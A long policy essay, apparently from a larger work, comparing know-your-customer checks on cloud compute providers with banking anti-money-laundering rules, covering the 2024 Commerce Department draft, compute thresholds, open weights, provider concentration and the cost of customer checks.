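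Suppose a hacker opened the photographer's account with a stolen passport. The account hosts a website for a week, then starts probing thousands of other companies' computers for weaknesses. The identity check has failed, but the provider can still see the probing and suspend the account, whatever name is on it. In Kraakman's terms, the identity check makes the provider a bouncer, while the abuse-deterrence programme makes it more of a chaperone.

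The eleven associations said many of their members already worked this way, and they wanted the department to emphasise these programmes over identity checks. The coalition supported the idea but objected to the terms of the exemption. One category of red flag was suspicious identity documents, which a provider could notice only if it already collected them. The department also set no deadline for deciding on applications and could revoke an exemption at any time.

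*IST Submits Comments on the Bureau of Industry and Security's Proposed Regulation* (2024), from the Institute for Security and Technology, a non-profit think tank, set out how to make the exemption usable. The institute wanted to reverse the default, so that providers would normally run abuse-deterrence programmes and use identity checks only if those were inadequate. It also wanted the department to publish the minimum that a programme must contain, and to suspend the one-year deadline for introducing identity checks while a provider made a genuine effort to set up its programme. If the department later found a programme inadequate, it would give the provider a chance to correct it, because a provider that suddenly lost its exemption would be breaking the law by having no identity checks.

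The institute also favoured the consortium that the draft had suggested. Members would use techniques that protect customers' privacy to pool information about attacks, and smaller providers would get tools and expertise that they could not afford alone. If one provider suspended our hacker, the next might recognise the same pattern before he had done much damage. That addresses the department's original complaint that hackers move from one American server to another. The institute hoped that providers in allied countries would join voluntarily, which would be a step towards the common standards that the Chamber said were missing.

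Abuse-deterrence programmes differ less from banking practice than their supporters suggest. Marlow's bank monitors the company's account as well as checking its papers, and American banks run red-flag programmes against identity theft. The draft's list of possible responses includes reopening an account under a new number, which makes more sense for a bank account than for a server. In effect, the objectors rejected bank-style identity checks when a customer signs up but accepted bank-style monitoring afterwards.

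Monitoring also has drawbacks. It covers every customer, Americans included, and the experience of banks suggests that most alarms will be false. The department would also have counted voluntary cooperation with the police in a provider's favour when considering an exemption. The Consumer Choice Center feared that this would encourage companies to hand over more customer information than the law required. Voci concedes that small providers may avoid looking for abuse, because what they find can damage their reputation or expose them to legal claims; Prodigy faced much the same incentive in 1995.

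Providers with an exemption would still have had to report foreign training runs, so these programmes did not replace the AI part of the draft. A provider can often tell from a server's activity that it is attacking other computers. But a company training a dangerous model may behave just like any other large customer, so the provider could monitor it for months without noticing anything suspicious.

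### What remains against a duty on a few large customers

The draft's two purposes concerned very different customers. A hacker wants a small, cheap server for a short time under a false name, while a frontier developer needs thousands of chips for months and has to negotiate a contract. A threshold high enough to single out the developer would exempt nearly every hacker, so a narrower duty would abandon the original aim of Executive Order 13984. In their joint letter, the objectors asked the department to deal with AI in a separate rule and acknowledged that a "more narrowly targeted approach" might have benefits.

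If the department had dropped the cybercrime part and required checks only on customers who rented enough compute to train a frontier model, whatever their nationality, providers would not have needed to sort Americans from foreigners. The definition would also have stopped being a problem, because blogs and photo albums use far less than 10^26 FLOP. Few small web hosts would have had to check anyone. The privacy objection would have applied only to the records of a few companies, although CDT's point about the law on disclosing customers' records would have remained.

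Lying would be harder too, since a stolen credit card will not pay Orrin's $43 million bill. But a genuine company with real money could still act for someone else. The Institute for Security and Technology had warned that foreign hackers would use American "strawman subscribers", people who open accounts on their behalf. A well-funded developer could do the same on a larger scale, through a properly registered company with a respectable director.

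The objection about what providers can see would still partly hold. The coalition said that its members could not monitor what customers ran, so they could not know who was training an AI model and should be able to rely on the customer's own statement. Banks have a similar concession, since Marlow's bank may normally accept what the company tells it about its owners. But the coalition also praised providers for detecting hackers by analysing account metadata, the records of how customers use a service. Those records should also show that a customer is using thousands of chips, though not whether the resulting model could help with a cyberattack, which the draft would have required providers to report. The coalition's objection is therefore strong against a duty defined by a model's capabilities, but much weaker against one defined by the amount of compute.

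The lack of evidence that identity checks work matters less if the aim is to keep chips from prohibited customers, because identifying those customers is then most of the job. If the aim is to prevent harm from dangerous models, the checks still have no record of success. The worry about losing business to foreign competitors may be even greater for large customers. A photographer is unlikely to look abroad for a cloud provider that asks fewer questions, but a company about to spend hundreds of millions of dollars might, if a foreign provider had enough chips.

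In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security issued a rule that is narrower in several of these ways. According to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), a supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that it knows will provide more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", the department's measure of chip speed, to a company headquartered in China or another restricted country. An Nvidia H100 is rated at about 15,800 units, so the threshold equals roughly 760 H100s. Heim and Egan thought a 10^26 FLOP run would need 48,000, about sixty times as many, so the rule covers many customers well below the frontier but not the photographer.

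The rule avoids some of the faults of the 2024 draft. It sets a numerical threshold, so a data centre does not have to judge what a model might be capable of. The threshold applies only to computing power for companies from restricted countries, which is close to what the eleven associations had wanted for the AI reports. The rule also covers foreign data centres that use American-controlled chips, which makes it harder for a customer to avoid the rule by going abroad. Separately, it requires licences to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, except to recipients headquartered in the United States.

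But suppliers and data centres still have to find out who is really using the chips. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) says that suppliers must ask whether a foreign data centre's customers are restricted companies, and treat a refusal to answer as a warning sign. The rule also covers customers that train models for restricted companies or supply models to them. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) therefore advises that operators may need to know who their customers' own customers are, who owns them and what they use the capacity for, and warns that existing contracts may not give operators the right to ask.

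## The view that compute is too unlike money to be controlled at the provider

Most critics of the 2024 draft objected to how the Commerce Department had designed the checks. A more sceptical view is that no design would work well, because compute doesn't behave like money. The money a bank controls stays in the financial system, but compute is gone once the customer has used it, and the provider has no control over the file the customer keeps. The sceptics add that the amount of compute a customer buys is a poor guide to how dangerous its model will be, so the provider would learn little even from an accurate count.

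### How money and compute behave

Suppose Marlow Components keeps the $28,500 it deposited in cash in its account for a year, then pays it to a German supplier. Marlow's bank and the supplier's bank both record the payment. The supplier pays its staff, the staff pay their rent, and the money passes through the banks again each time. If Marlow's bank notices nothing, another bank still might, and an investigator can start at either end of a payment and trace it to the other. Banknotes leave no such trail while they pass from hand to hand, which is one reason to make banks report large cash deposits.

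An hour on one of Orrin Labs' chips has a much shorter history. The provider supplies it and Orrin uses it up. Orrin can't save unused hours for later. There is normally one supplier and one user, so there is one set of records, and if the provider misses something, no other firm will handle the same hour later and have a chance to notice. A reseller can lengthen the chain, because several firms may trade a block of hours before anyone uses it, but the trading has to stop when the hours begin.

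Some people in finance do describe compute as money. CME Group (2026), which runs derivatives exchanges, called it "the currency of the AI age" when it announced plans for futures on the rental prices of two Nvidia chips, the H100 and the newer B200. A futures contract lets a buyer fix a price today for a later date, and each of these would represent a month's rent for one chip. CME hoped to start trading on 5 October 2026, but The Information's *Wall Street's GPU Futures Push Stalls at the CFTC* reported that it would not have regulatory approval by then. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American derivatives, had asked for public comments on such contracts. *CFTC weighs approach to compute derivatives as AI economy expands* (Srinivasan, 2026) reported that the commission had more than 100 responses at the end of October and that the exchanges were still preparing.

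Compute differs from a currency in ways that make it difficult to trade. A trader can buy gold today, store it and deliver it in six months, so the futures price can't rise far above today's price plus the cost of storage and interest. Finance Magnates' *CFTC Plans AI Compute Derivatives Consultation as CME Targets October 5* points out that nobody can store unused chip time and sell it later, so today's price doesn't limit the futures price in the same way. CME's contracts would also track a price index, so a developer that owned one would have some protection against rising rents but would still have to get the chips from a provider.

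As with money, a supplier can measure compute and refuse to supply it. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by Sastry and colleagues, argues that governing AI through compute is feasible because compute is detectable, excludable (a supplier can keep someone from using it) and quantifiable, and because its supply chain is concentrated. These properties help a supplier or a government before a customer has used the compute, but are little help afterwards.

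### After the money has moved, and after the model is finished

Suppose the police conclude in March that Marlow laundered money the previous autumn. A court can freeze whatever is left in the account, and the government can try to confiscate it. Launderers know this and move or spend their money quickly, so the authorities may recover only part of it. But the launderer loses whatever they do take. A late discovery is still useful, so the law can give a bank 30 days to report a suspicion and let it keep the account open in the meantime.

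Suppose the government concludes, a month after Orrin has finished training, that Orrin should never have had the chips. The provider can close the account and hand over its records, but it can't take back the computing, and Orrin still has the weights. A court could order the company to delete them, and an honest company would probably obey, but no outsider could be certain that every copy was gone. If Orrin had published the weights, the order would be pointless because strangers would have copies.

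A provider can cut off a customer, which Egan and Heim count as an advantage of renting out chips over exporting them, but this power lasts only as long as the customer still needs the chips. Once training ends, the model's weights are as hard to recover as an exported chip and far easier to copy.

A compute provider can do the equivalent of freezing an account, but not of seizing the proceeds. It has most control before a job starts and loses some every day the job runs. Developers save copies of their unfinished weights at intervals so that they don't lose weeks of work if a machine breaks. If a provider cut Orrin off at 80% of a 10^26 FLOP threshold, Orrin might already hold a model trained with close to 8 × 10^25 FLOP, and could continue training it elsewhere from the last saved copy. An order to suspend a customer should therefore cover its stored files as well as its chips, though it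 would still miss anything the customer had already downloaded.

This is an argument for checking the customer before a large job starts. Egan and Heim's warnings at 50% and 80% of the threshold are a weaker safeguard than a bank's monitoring, because a bank that reacts late may still find money in the account.

The provider still has some control after training, because a finished model needs chips to run. Heim and colleagues suggest that a provider acting as an enforcer could refuse to run an unlicensed model or disable an AI system that behaves like a computer worm. These powers matter much more for a service with millions of users, which needs many chips every day, than for a small group that has a copy of the weights and wants a few answers from it on its own machines.

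### Splitting a deposit and splitting a training run

The difference in how money and compute behave also affects structuring. A man with $50,000 in cash who wants to avoid a currency transaction report can make six deposits of about $8,300 on six different days, each below the $10,000 threshold. He spends some time in a queue, but he ends up with the full $50,000 in his account, and the money is as useful as it was before he divided it. The pattern of deposits may still expose him, as Marlow's did. Egan and Heim note that customers became more evasive once American banks began reporting in earnest after 1985.

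Compare a training run of 10^26 FLOP. If each chip does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, which is 40% of a peak of 10^15, the run takes

10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14) ÷ 3,600 ≈ 69.4 million chip-hours

In mid-October 2026, customers were paying $2.74 an hour for an H100, according to a transaction index reported in EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). At that price the whole run costs about $190 million. If the developer divides it into ten equal parts, each takes 6.9 million chip-hours and costs $19 million, over 2,000 times the size of each cash deposit. Even a hundredth of the run would cost $1.9 million. Finishing one of the ten parts in 60 days would take about 4,800 chips. A provider is unlikely to rent that many to a stranger with a new email address, if only because it wants to be paid.

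Compute does not add up the way cash does, either. Ten separate runs of 10^25 FLOP produce ten smaller models. To end up with one large model, the developer has to combine the work, which takes time and skilled engineers. Researchers have trained models on hardware spread over several sites, and *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024) suggests that it may be infeasible to trace such training when the machines belong to many different participants.

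Splitting is therefore much harder for a developer than for a launderer, and this difference between compute and money helps the controls. But a provider can tell from a $19 million bill only that it has a serious customer, not that nine other providers have sent the same customer the same bill. Egan and Heim would make each provider responsible for noticing when one customer poses as several, and suspect that providers already do something like this to stop people getting round their terms and conditions. Noticing that one customer is using several providers would require competitors to compare their records.

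The bill is also only a rough guide to how much compute a job used. EconoTimes gives a median advertised price of $3.53 an hour for the same week, which would put the run at $245 million instead of $190 million. Heim and Egan had assumed $5 an hour in 2023. More recently, SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reported a 40% rise in H100 rents as demand outran supply. In CME's announcement, the head of the company that compiles the price indexes says that two buyers of identical capacity could pay "wildly different prices". A dollar threshold would catch different jobs from month to month, so providers would do better to count chip-hours or operations and treat a large bill as a reason to look more closely.

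### Why the count may say little about the model

A threshold in operations has a different weakness, which is that it doesn't measure how capable the resulting model is. Training with 10^26 FLOP might produce an outstanding model or a mediocre one, and what developers can achieve with that much computation changes from year to year. A bank that counts $50,000 in criminal cash, by contrast, knows how much money the criminal is trying to hide.

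Hooker's main objection is to treating the number of computing operations as a measure of danger. She was head of Cohere For AI, the research arm of the AI company Cohere, when she concluded that compute thresholds were "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Cohere develops models and has an interest in how governments regulate them; its policy paper *The Limits of Thresholds* draws on her essay. Hooker does accept that larger models amplify some risks, such as toxic text and leaks of private data. She also accepts that the number of operations is the same whatever chip performs them, and that cloud providers could probably work it out.

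Much of her evidence concerns small models that beat large ones. Llama-3 8B, a model with 8 billion *parameters* (the adjustable numbers that make up the weights), easily outperformed Falcon 180B, with 180 billion. Aya 23 8B did the same to BLOOM 176B with only 4.5% of its parameters. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of models, the best daily scores among models with up to 13 billion parameters rose from an average of 38.59% to 77.15% in about two years. Hooker attributes such gains to cleaner data, training to follow instructions, and *distillation*, in which a small model learns from the output of a larger one.

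These comparisons weaken the case for a compute threshold less than they seem to, because parameters measure a model's size, not the computation used to train it. By a common rule of thumb, the FLOP needed to train a language model is about six times the number of parameters times the number of *tokens*, the fragments of text it learns from. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens would take about 7 × 10^23 FLOP, while a 176-billion-parameter model trained on 400 billion tokens would take about 4 × 10^23. A provider that counted operations would therefore rank the smaller model above the larger one, which is the right order if the smaller one performs better.

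However, better methods reduce the compute needed for a given level of performance. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes this as the most widely discussed structural threat to governing AI through compute. Suppose, for illustration, that the requirement halves every year. In a little over three years, a developer could match a model that takes 10^26 FLOP today with 10^25 FLOP, and renting the compute would cost $19 million instead of $190 million at October 2026 prices. That developer would be as far below the threshold as someone who had split the original run into ten parts, but would not have had to split a run or deceive anyone.

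Meanwhile, larger budgets push more models over the same threshold. Hooker wrote in 2024 that no deployed model had reached 10^26 FLOP. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives a median forecast of 81 models above that threshold by the end of 2028, and 165 above the European Union AI Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, though one developer may account for several models. With a fixed threshold, the government can therefore receive more reports about models that are no longer remarkable, while customers whom nobody checks gain access to capabilities that once worried it.

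The case is stronger still for specialised models. Executive Order 14110 set a separate, lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as protein sequences. According to Hooker, xTrimoPGLM had already exceeded it sixfold and many other models were within a factor of ten of it, although they did not appear clearly riskier than their predecessors. Other models, such as Hooker's example of Galactica-120B, could work with biological sequences but would have escaped this threshold because most of their training data was not biological.

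The practical advantages of controlling compute largely disappear for runs of about 10^23 FLOP. A run of 10^23 FLOP would use 48 chips for 60 days and cost about $190,000 at October 2026 prices, which a university laboratory could afford. Egan and Heim leave models trained at this scale to other safeguards, so their scheme offers little protection against some of the biological risks that people most often cite as reasons to control AI.

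### What happens after training

A model's capability also depends on more than its training. A developer can have the model work through a problem in steps, or generate many answers and keep the best. The developer can also connect the model to a search system or let it read whole books along with a question. Hooker cites an estimate that some of these techniques bring gains of 5 to 20 times. They add little or nothing to the training total, so a threshold on training compute does not account for them.

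In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), Toby Ord argues that enough compute at the point of use might make a model trained below the threshold as powerful as one trained above it. He adds that a model at the level of GPT-4 may be unable to make good use of 100,000 times the usual inference compute, because its performance levels off until researchers find a way past the plateau. But he reproduces a chart in which performance kept improving over a 10,000-fold increase. Governments could try to add inference to the threshold, but whether a system exceeded the threshold would then depend on how each person used the system as well as how the developer had built it.

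A provider would notice some of this extra work, because it bills for inference too. If an ordinary answer costs one cent to produce and a customer spends 10,000 times as much on each one, each answer costs $100. A million of them would cost $100 million, which the provider could hardly overlook, but fifty would cost only $5,000. The provider could therefore tell the scale of the activity from the bill of a business that sells answers, but not from the bill of someone who needs only a few very good answers to a dangerous question.

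Openly released weights are probably the sceptics' best point, and the one with the least parallel in banking. A launderer who gives money away no longer has it, but a developer that publishes its weights still has them, and everyone who downloads them gets a copy. Hooker observes that developers often release models between stages of training, and that others then continue the training. The most downloaded models on Hugging Face, a model-sharing website, are *base models*, which are especially suited to further training. This makes it hard to say whose compute should count towards the total.

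Publishing a model also makes further training cheap. *Fine-tuning*, which adapts a finished model to a particular purpose, typically takes less than 1% of the compute of the original training, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. If the original took 10^26 FLOP, 1% would be 10^24, or about $1.9 million at October 2026 prices. Even if the original provider checked its customer thoroughly and found a respectable company, someone else can adapt the published model, perhaps through another provider or on their own chips, with far less compute than the threshold.

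SemiAnalysis says the use of open models, such as GLM and Kimi K2.5, has soared, and counts this among the reasons for the chip shortage. As long as open models trail the best closed ones, controls on training can delay the spread of a new capability by roughly the time open models take to catch up. Once a comparable model is open, a provider achieves very little by refusing to let a customer train another.

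### The first model at a new level

Defenders of thresholds accept much of this but reply that it does not apply to the most capable models, which matter most. Better methods help developers match last year's best model with less compute, but the leading developers have the same methods and more chips. If the compute needed for a given capability halves in a year, a smaller company can match last year's 10^26 FLOP model with 5 × 10^25 FLOP. A leading company that uses 10^26 FLOP again gets the equivalent of 2 × 10^26 FLOP at last year's efficiency. The first model with a new and possibly dangerous ability should therefore still come from one of the largest training runs, even if smaller runs later reproduce that ability.

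Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* defends compute thresholds. It concedes that small models sometimes outperform larger ones, but says that the most advanced language models have consistently been those trained with the most compute. Because the leading companies were investing in still larger models, it expected new risks to appear in those models first. A government could use a threshold to identify which models to examine, then test them, warn others or prepare defences before many people could afford to build something similar.

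This reply is probably right about general-purpose models, provided that the threshold is updated as frontier models advance and serves only as a first filter. Hooker herself recommends a threshold that adjusts automatically to the models released each year, and a risk index that combines compute with other measures. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), by Heim and Koessler, likewise treats compute as one tool among many, to be supplemented by tests of what a model can do. On that view, a government would use the provider's count to decide which models to test first, and rely on the tests to determine whether a model is dangerous.

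## How many customers and providers there are, and how they are tied

Even if a government uses the provider's count only as a first filter, it needs few enough providers to supervise and few enough customers to test. The number of providers depends on the definition. Kevin Xu refers to a handful of clouds, compared with more than 4,000 American banks. But the Internet Infrastructure Coalition thought the 2024 draft might cover 17,000 businesses, about four times the number of banks. In its own analysis in the Federal Register (2024), the Commerce Department said that four large providers dominated the market, but that the number of small ones was hard to determine.

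Xu's count is more useful for frontier AI because a web host with a few hundred servers can't train a frontier model. In banking, size matters less, since a small-town bank can take a launderer's deposits about as easily as a national bank.

### Who owns the chips

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the growth of AI, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. It measures compute in *H100-equivalents*, which express a chip's peak speed as a number of Nvidia H100s. The figures are based on company disclosures and analysts' estimates, and exclude chips smuggled into China.

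A company's share of AI compute can differ from its share of the rental market. Meta owned about 10% of the total but has no cloud business, and Google uses much of its compute itself. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, Amazon, Microsoft and Google are the three largest cloud companies and almost certainly the three largest providers of AI compute. Oracle uses its AI chips mainly to serve cloud customers. These four are the large firms that could refuse to rent chips to a developer, and together they own perhaps 60% of the world's AI compute.

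Companies outside the top five owned the other 29%, or nearly 6 million of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents that chip makers had sold by the end of 2025. At Heim and Egan's figure of 48,000 H100s for a 10^26 FLOP run, that was enough in theory for about 120 such runs at once. But many of these chips are in China, in clusters too small for such a run, or in use for something else, so far fewer than 120 of these companies could host one.

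But total compute is growing so fast that the number of capable providers can rise even as the smaller providers' share falls. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025. The companies outside the top five had more than twice as much compute at the end of 2025 as in early 2024, even though their share shrank. If the threshold stays at 10^26 FLOP, more of them will be able to host a run above it each year.

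### Who uses them

There are few frontier developers, though more than in 2023. Epoch AI has identified 33 models, released or announced by mid-2025, that probably took at least 10^25 FLOP to train. They come from twelve developers, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, as well as Mistral in France, ByteDance, Zhipu and Huawei in China, and the Saudi oil company Aramco. Another 22 models were probably below that threshold, but Epoch AI could not rule them out. Many of the estimates are rough, because developers often don't publish the figures and Epoch AI has to infer them from a model's test scores.

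Only two of the 33 appear to have passed 10^26 FLOP, xAI's Grok-3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, and the compute estimate for Claude Opus 4 is speculative. Heim and Egan's figure of "fewer than a dozen" developers near that level was therefore still about right in mid-2025, but it will not stay right for long. Epoch AI projected about 30 models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. Some developers will account for several of these models, but 200 models are unlikely to come from only twelve companies.

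A count of models also leaves out customers who use very large amounts of compute without training a frontier model. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five leading developers were using for training, research and inference in December 2025.

| Developer | Compute used, in millions of H100-equivalents (90% interval) | Where it mainly comes from |
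|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 (1.25–2.19) | Rented from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 (1.01–2.55) | Its parent company, Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 (0.84–1.72) | Rented from Amazon and Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 (0.61–1.64) | Its parent company, Meta |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 (0.55–0.70) | Its parent company, SpaceX |

Together they used about 6.1 million. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the amount in operation at roughly 16 million, assuming chips take three months to install, which leaves nearly 10 million for everyone else. Smaller developers use some of it, as do companies that run openly released models. Much of the rest goes into generating video, doing biological research and choosing which posts and advertisements people see. A provider that counts only operations can't tell these uses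 from training a frontier model.

A customer with 48,000 H100s reaches 10^26 FLOP in 60 days, and one with 7,900 reaches it in a year of constant use, so a scheme that adds up each customer's total use would cover smaller customers too. Ten million H100-equivalents, split into groups of 7,900, would make about 1,250 customers. The real number must be much lower, because Google and Meta alone use a large part of those chips for their own products, but a regulator should plan for a few hundred customers above the threshold rather than a dozen. A bank regulator, by comparison, has to plan for a country with more than 250 million adults, most of whom have at least one account.

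### What one check costs

Estimates of the cost of one check differ by a factor of more than 100. In its 2024 draft, the Commerce Department estimated 20 minutes and $39 per customer. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition replied with a 2022 survey of banks by Fenergo, a company that sells them compliance software. According to the survey, a bank spent $500 to $4,500 reviewing one client and took 31 to 210 days.

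Neither estimate fits a large compute customer well. Twenty minutes is enough to check a passport but not to find out who controls a foreign holding company. The survey's figures presumably describe business clients with complicated ownership, since a bank would not take a month to check a student opening a current account. They therefore reflect the cost of a thorough check rather than what banks spend on a typical customer.

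Suppose compute providers have 300 large customers in all, and a medium-sized bank has a million accounts. Giving every customer the same check would then cost:

| Cost of one check | 300 large compute customers | A million bank accounts |
|---|---|---|
| $39 | $11,700 | $39 million |
| $500 | $150,000 | $500 million |
| $4,500 | $1.35 million | $4.5 billion |
| $100,000 | $30 million | $100 billion |

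The bank can afford to give every customer only the check in the first row. If an ordinary account earns it $200 a year, a $4,500 check would take over 22 years to pay for itself. The bank therefore checks most customers briefly and saves the thorough check for those it considers risky, so a launderer who looks ordinary gets little attention. Compute providers could check every large customer thoroughly. Spending $100,000 on each, enough to pay an investigator for several months, would add about 0.2% to a bill like Orrin's $43 million. Even with 1,250 customers instead of 300, checks at $4,500 each would cost less than $6 million in total.

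Time may be a tighter limit than money. A review that takes 210 days lasts more than three times as long as a 60-day training run. That delay would be a problem for customers that need more chips next month, though not for those that negotiate their contracts a year ahead. In the Fenergo survey, nearly all the banks had between 500 and 3,000 people working on customer checks, and most did 2,000 to 4,000 reviews a month, or at most eight per person. At one review per person per month, 25 people could review all 300 compute customers once a year, but they would have to know something about AI as well as company ownership, and cloud companies may not have people with those skills.

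The department estimated that the draft rule as a whole would cost between $270,672 and $171.7 million. The range was so wide mostly because the department didn't know how many firms and customers the rule would affect. It assumed that each provider would open between 100 and 1,000 accounts a year that needed checking. At $39 per check, 25 providers with 100 such accounts each would spend $97,500 a year, while the coalition's 17,000 providers with 1,000 each would spend $663 million. A regulator that wants to keep costs down should therefore focus more on how many customers the rule covers than on the price of each check.

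### Developers that supply themselves

Because there are so few providers and customers, thorough checks are affordable, but the provider and the customer are also often the same company. Of the 6.1 million H100-equivalents that the five developers used, 3.2 million went to Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI, which get most of their chips from their parent companies. About half of the compute at the frontier therefore reaches developers without going through an independent provider.

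Heim and colleagues count the parent company as a provider, which settles who has to keep the records but doesn't make the provider independent of its customer. If a manager at one of Google's data centres thought that DeepMind had started a run it should have reported, he would have to report his own employer. A gatekeeper also has to be able to refuse a customer, and the manager could hardly cut DeepMind off for long if Google's chief executive wanted the run to continue.

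The chip maker could act as an outside check on some of these developers. Epoch AI reports that Nvidia's top four or five customers brought in about half of its data-centre revenue between 2024 and 2026. A government could learn from Nvidia's sales records roughly how much capacity Meta or SpaceX had bought, though not what either was doing with it. Google is harder to check this way because it is the developer, the compute provider and the designer of its own chip, the TPU. It owned more AI compute than any other company at the end of 2025, a lead that Epoch AI attributes to the TPU.

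Banking offers a partial answer, because the state sends examiners into banks instead of relying on them to report their own crimes. Examining every company that rents a server would be hopeless, but only three of the five leading developers supply their own computing power, so inspectors could visit all three. The small number helps as long as the government inspects the companies itself and doesn't expect one part of a company to police another.

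### When the provider depends on the customer

OpenAI and Anthropic rent compute from other companies, but they are not ordinary customers, because Microsoft owns shares in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google own shares in Anthropic. Heim and colleagues note that by 2024 such ties had drawn an inquiry by the US Federal Trade Commission and an investigation by the British competition authority.

Anthropic's largest known site is Project Rainier, a campus in Indiana that Amazon filled with its own Trainium2 chips. Epoch AI estimates its capacity at around 500,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, about two-fifths of the compute Anthropic was then using. If Amazon cut Anthropic off, Amazon would have to find new customers for chips that fewer developers know how to use than Nvidia's, and its shares in Anthropic would presumably lose value.

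OpenAI reportedly spent $16 billion on cloud compute in 2025, and its president has testified that it would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026. Its main providers have been Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, a cloud company that specialises in AI. Microsoft also owns part of OpenAI and sells access to its models through Microsoft's own cloud, with part of the revenue going to OpenAI. If a suspicion about OpenAI proved correct, Microsoft would therefore lose money as a provider, an owner and a reseller.

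In 2026 Anthropic also agreed to rent the whole of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis with around 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of its successor, Colossus 2. It will pay up to $15 billion a year, more than it spent on all its compute in 2025. SpaceX owns both data centres and also rents capacity to Google. Its SpaceXAI develops models that compete with Anthropic's, so under a customer-check scheme Anthropic would have to tell a rival what it planned to do with the chips, and perhaps when it was about to start a very large run.

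A compute provider has a stronger incentive than a bank to overlook a customer's suspicious activity. Few banks would notice the loss of one customer among a million, but a provider that loses a $15 billion contract has to explain it to its shareholders. The provider is therefore likely to give its largest customers the benefit of the doubt, while a scheme aimed at those customers needs the provider to scrutinize them.

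One advantage of these ties is that a shareholder that builds a campus for one customer knows far more about that customer than Marlow's bank knows about Marlow. Amazon, for example, knows who runs Anthropic without a beneficial-ownership form. For the best-known developers, an identity check adds almost nothing, and the difficulty is getting a provider to act on what it already knows. The check is more useful for a customer like Orrin Labs, which is large enough to matter but new to the provider.

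### When the provider refuses

If Marlow's bank closes its account, Marlow can try thousands of others. It may lose a few weeks, but one bank's mistake will seldom ruin an honest importer. If enough banks refuse it, though, the company may be in real trouble.

Orrin has fewer providers to choose from. Only a few have 10,000 linked chips to spare, and in a shortage like the one in 2026, larger developers may already have booked them. An established company could perhaps survive several months without its main provider, but a start-up whose investors are waiting for its first model might not.

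If a provider suspended a run on 48,000 H100s for a week to investigate a suspicion, the idle chips would cost about $22 million at October 2026 prices. Banks can tolerate many false alarms because an officer can dismiss most of them without the customer noticing. A compute provider could also investigate quietly while the run continued, but if it suspended the customer after every alarm, the false alarms would soon cost more than all the identity checks combined.

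Refusing service is a powerful threat, but it may destroy a customer's company, so it is poorly suited to routine use. A provider will hesitate to refuse even when the evidence is good, and a government that can order a refusal has great power over a private business. Checks before the contract begins do less damage, because a customer that fails them hasn't yet built its plans around the chips. With an existing customer, a provider could refuse to add capacity or limit the cluster's speed before considering closing the account. Heim and colleagues' proposal that the government decide on penalties is also easier to carry out with a few hundred customers than with millions, since an official could look at each case.

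The largest developers have made themselves harder to cut off by renting from several providers. OpenAI has added Google and Amazon to its earlier providers. Anthropic rents from Amazon, Google, CoreWeave and SpaceX, and Meta, despite owning many chips, has signed rental deals with Google, Oracle and CoreWeave. One provider's refusal is therefore less likely to ruin such a customer if the refusal is mistaken, or to stop it if the refusal is justified.

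Structuring is harder to recognise in compute than in banking. Three cash deposits of $9,500 look suspicious because honest businesses seldom have a reason to divide their takings that way. Honest AI developers routinely divide their work among providers, because no single provider has enough chips or because they don't want to depend on one. A provider that learns its customer also rents from three competitors can therefore conclude only that the customer is large.

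### Who can afford the duty

Xu worried that customer checks would strengthen the largest cloud providers. That depends mainly on where the threshold is set. The Commerce Department assumed that a provider would spend about 274 hours, or seven working weeks, learning about its 2024 rule and setting up an identification programme. But a member of the Internet Infrastructure Coalition estimated that a smaller company would need at least a year of engineering work and more than $1 million.

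The coalition has an interest in a high figure, but banking experience suggests it isn't absurd. In a survey by the American Fintech Council, a trade association, more than half of the companies that responded spent at least $1 million each year on technology and outside vendors for anti-money-laundering work, not counting staff.

A provider that rented out 48,000 H100s around the clock at October 2026 prices would take in about $1.15 billion a year, so a $1 million programme would cost it less than 0.1% of its revenue. A provider with 760 H100s, roughly the threshold in the November 2026 export rule, would take in about $18 million, and the same programme would cost it over 5%. A small web host with revenue of $2 million would spend half of it on the programme. A duty on providers that can host frontier training would therefore hardly affect competition, while a duty on every cloud company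 could drive small firms out of business. Heim and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about their own scheme, which covers only providers with large-scale AI infrastructure and customers whose jobs cost tens of millions of dollars or more.

The department considered exempting small providers from its 2024 rule but decided against it, because hackers could use a small provider as easily as a large one. That is true of hackers, and banking law covers small banks for the same reason. Fixed compliance costs burden small firms most in both industries, but the reason for imposing those costs on small firms doesn't apply to frontier training, which can't be done as easily on a small provider as on a large one.

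Newer providers might in time make the market less concentrated. CoreWeave already serves OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, and SpaceX became a major provider by renting out data centres that xAI had built for itself. So far they have not reduced the hyperscalers' share of the chips, which rose through 2025. The newer providers often supply the hyperscalers. According to Epoch AI, Microsoft rents some of its capacity from specialist providers and rents it out to its own customers.

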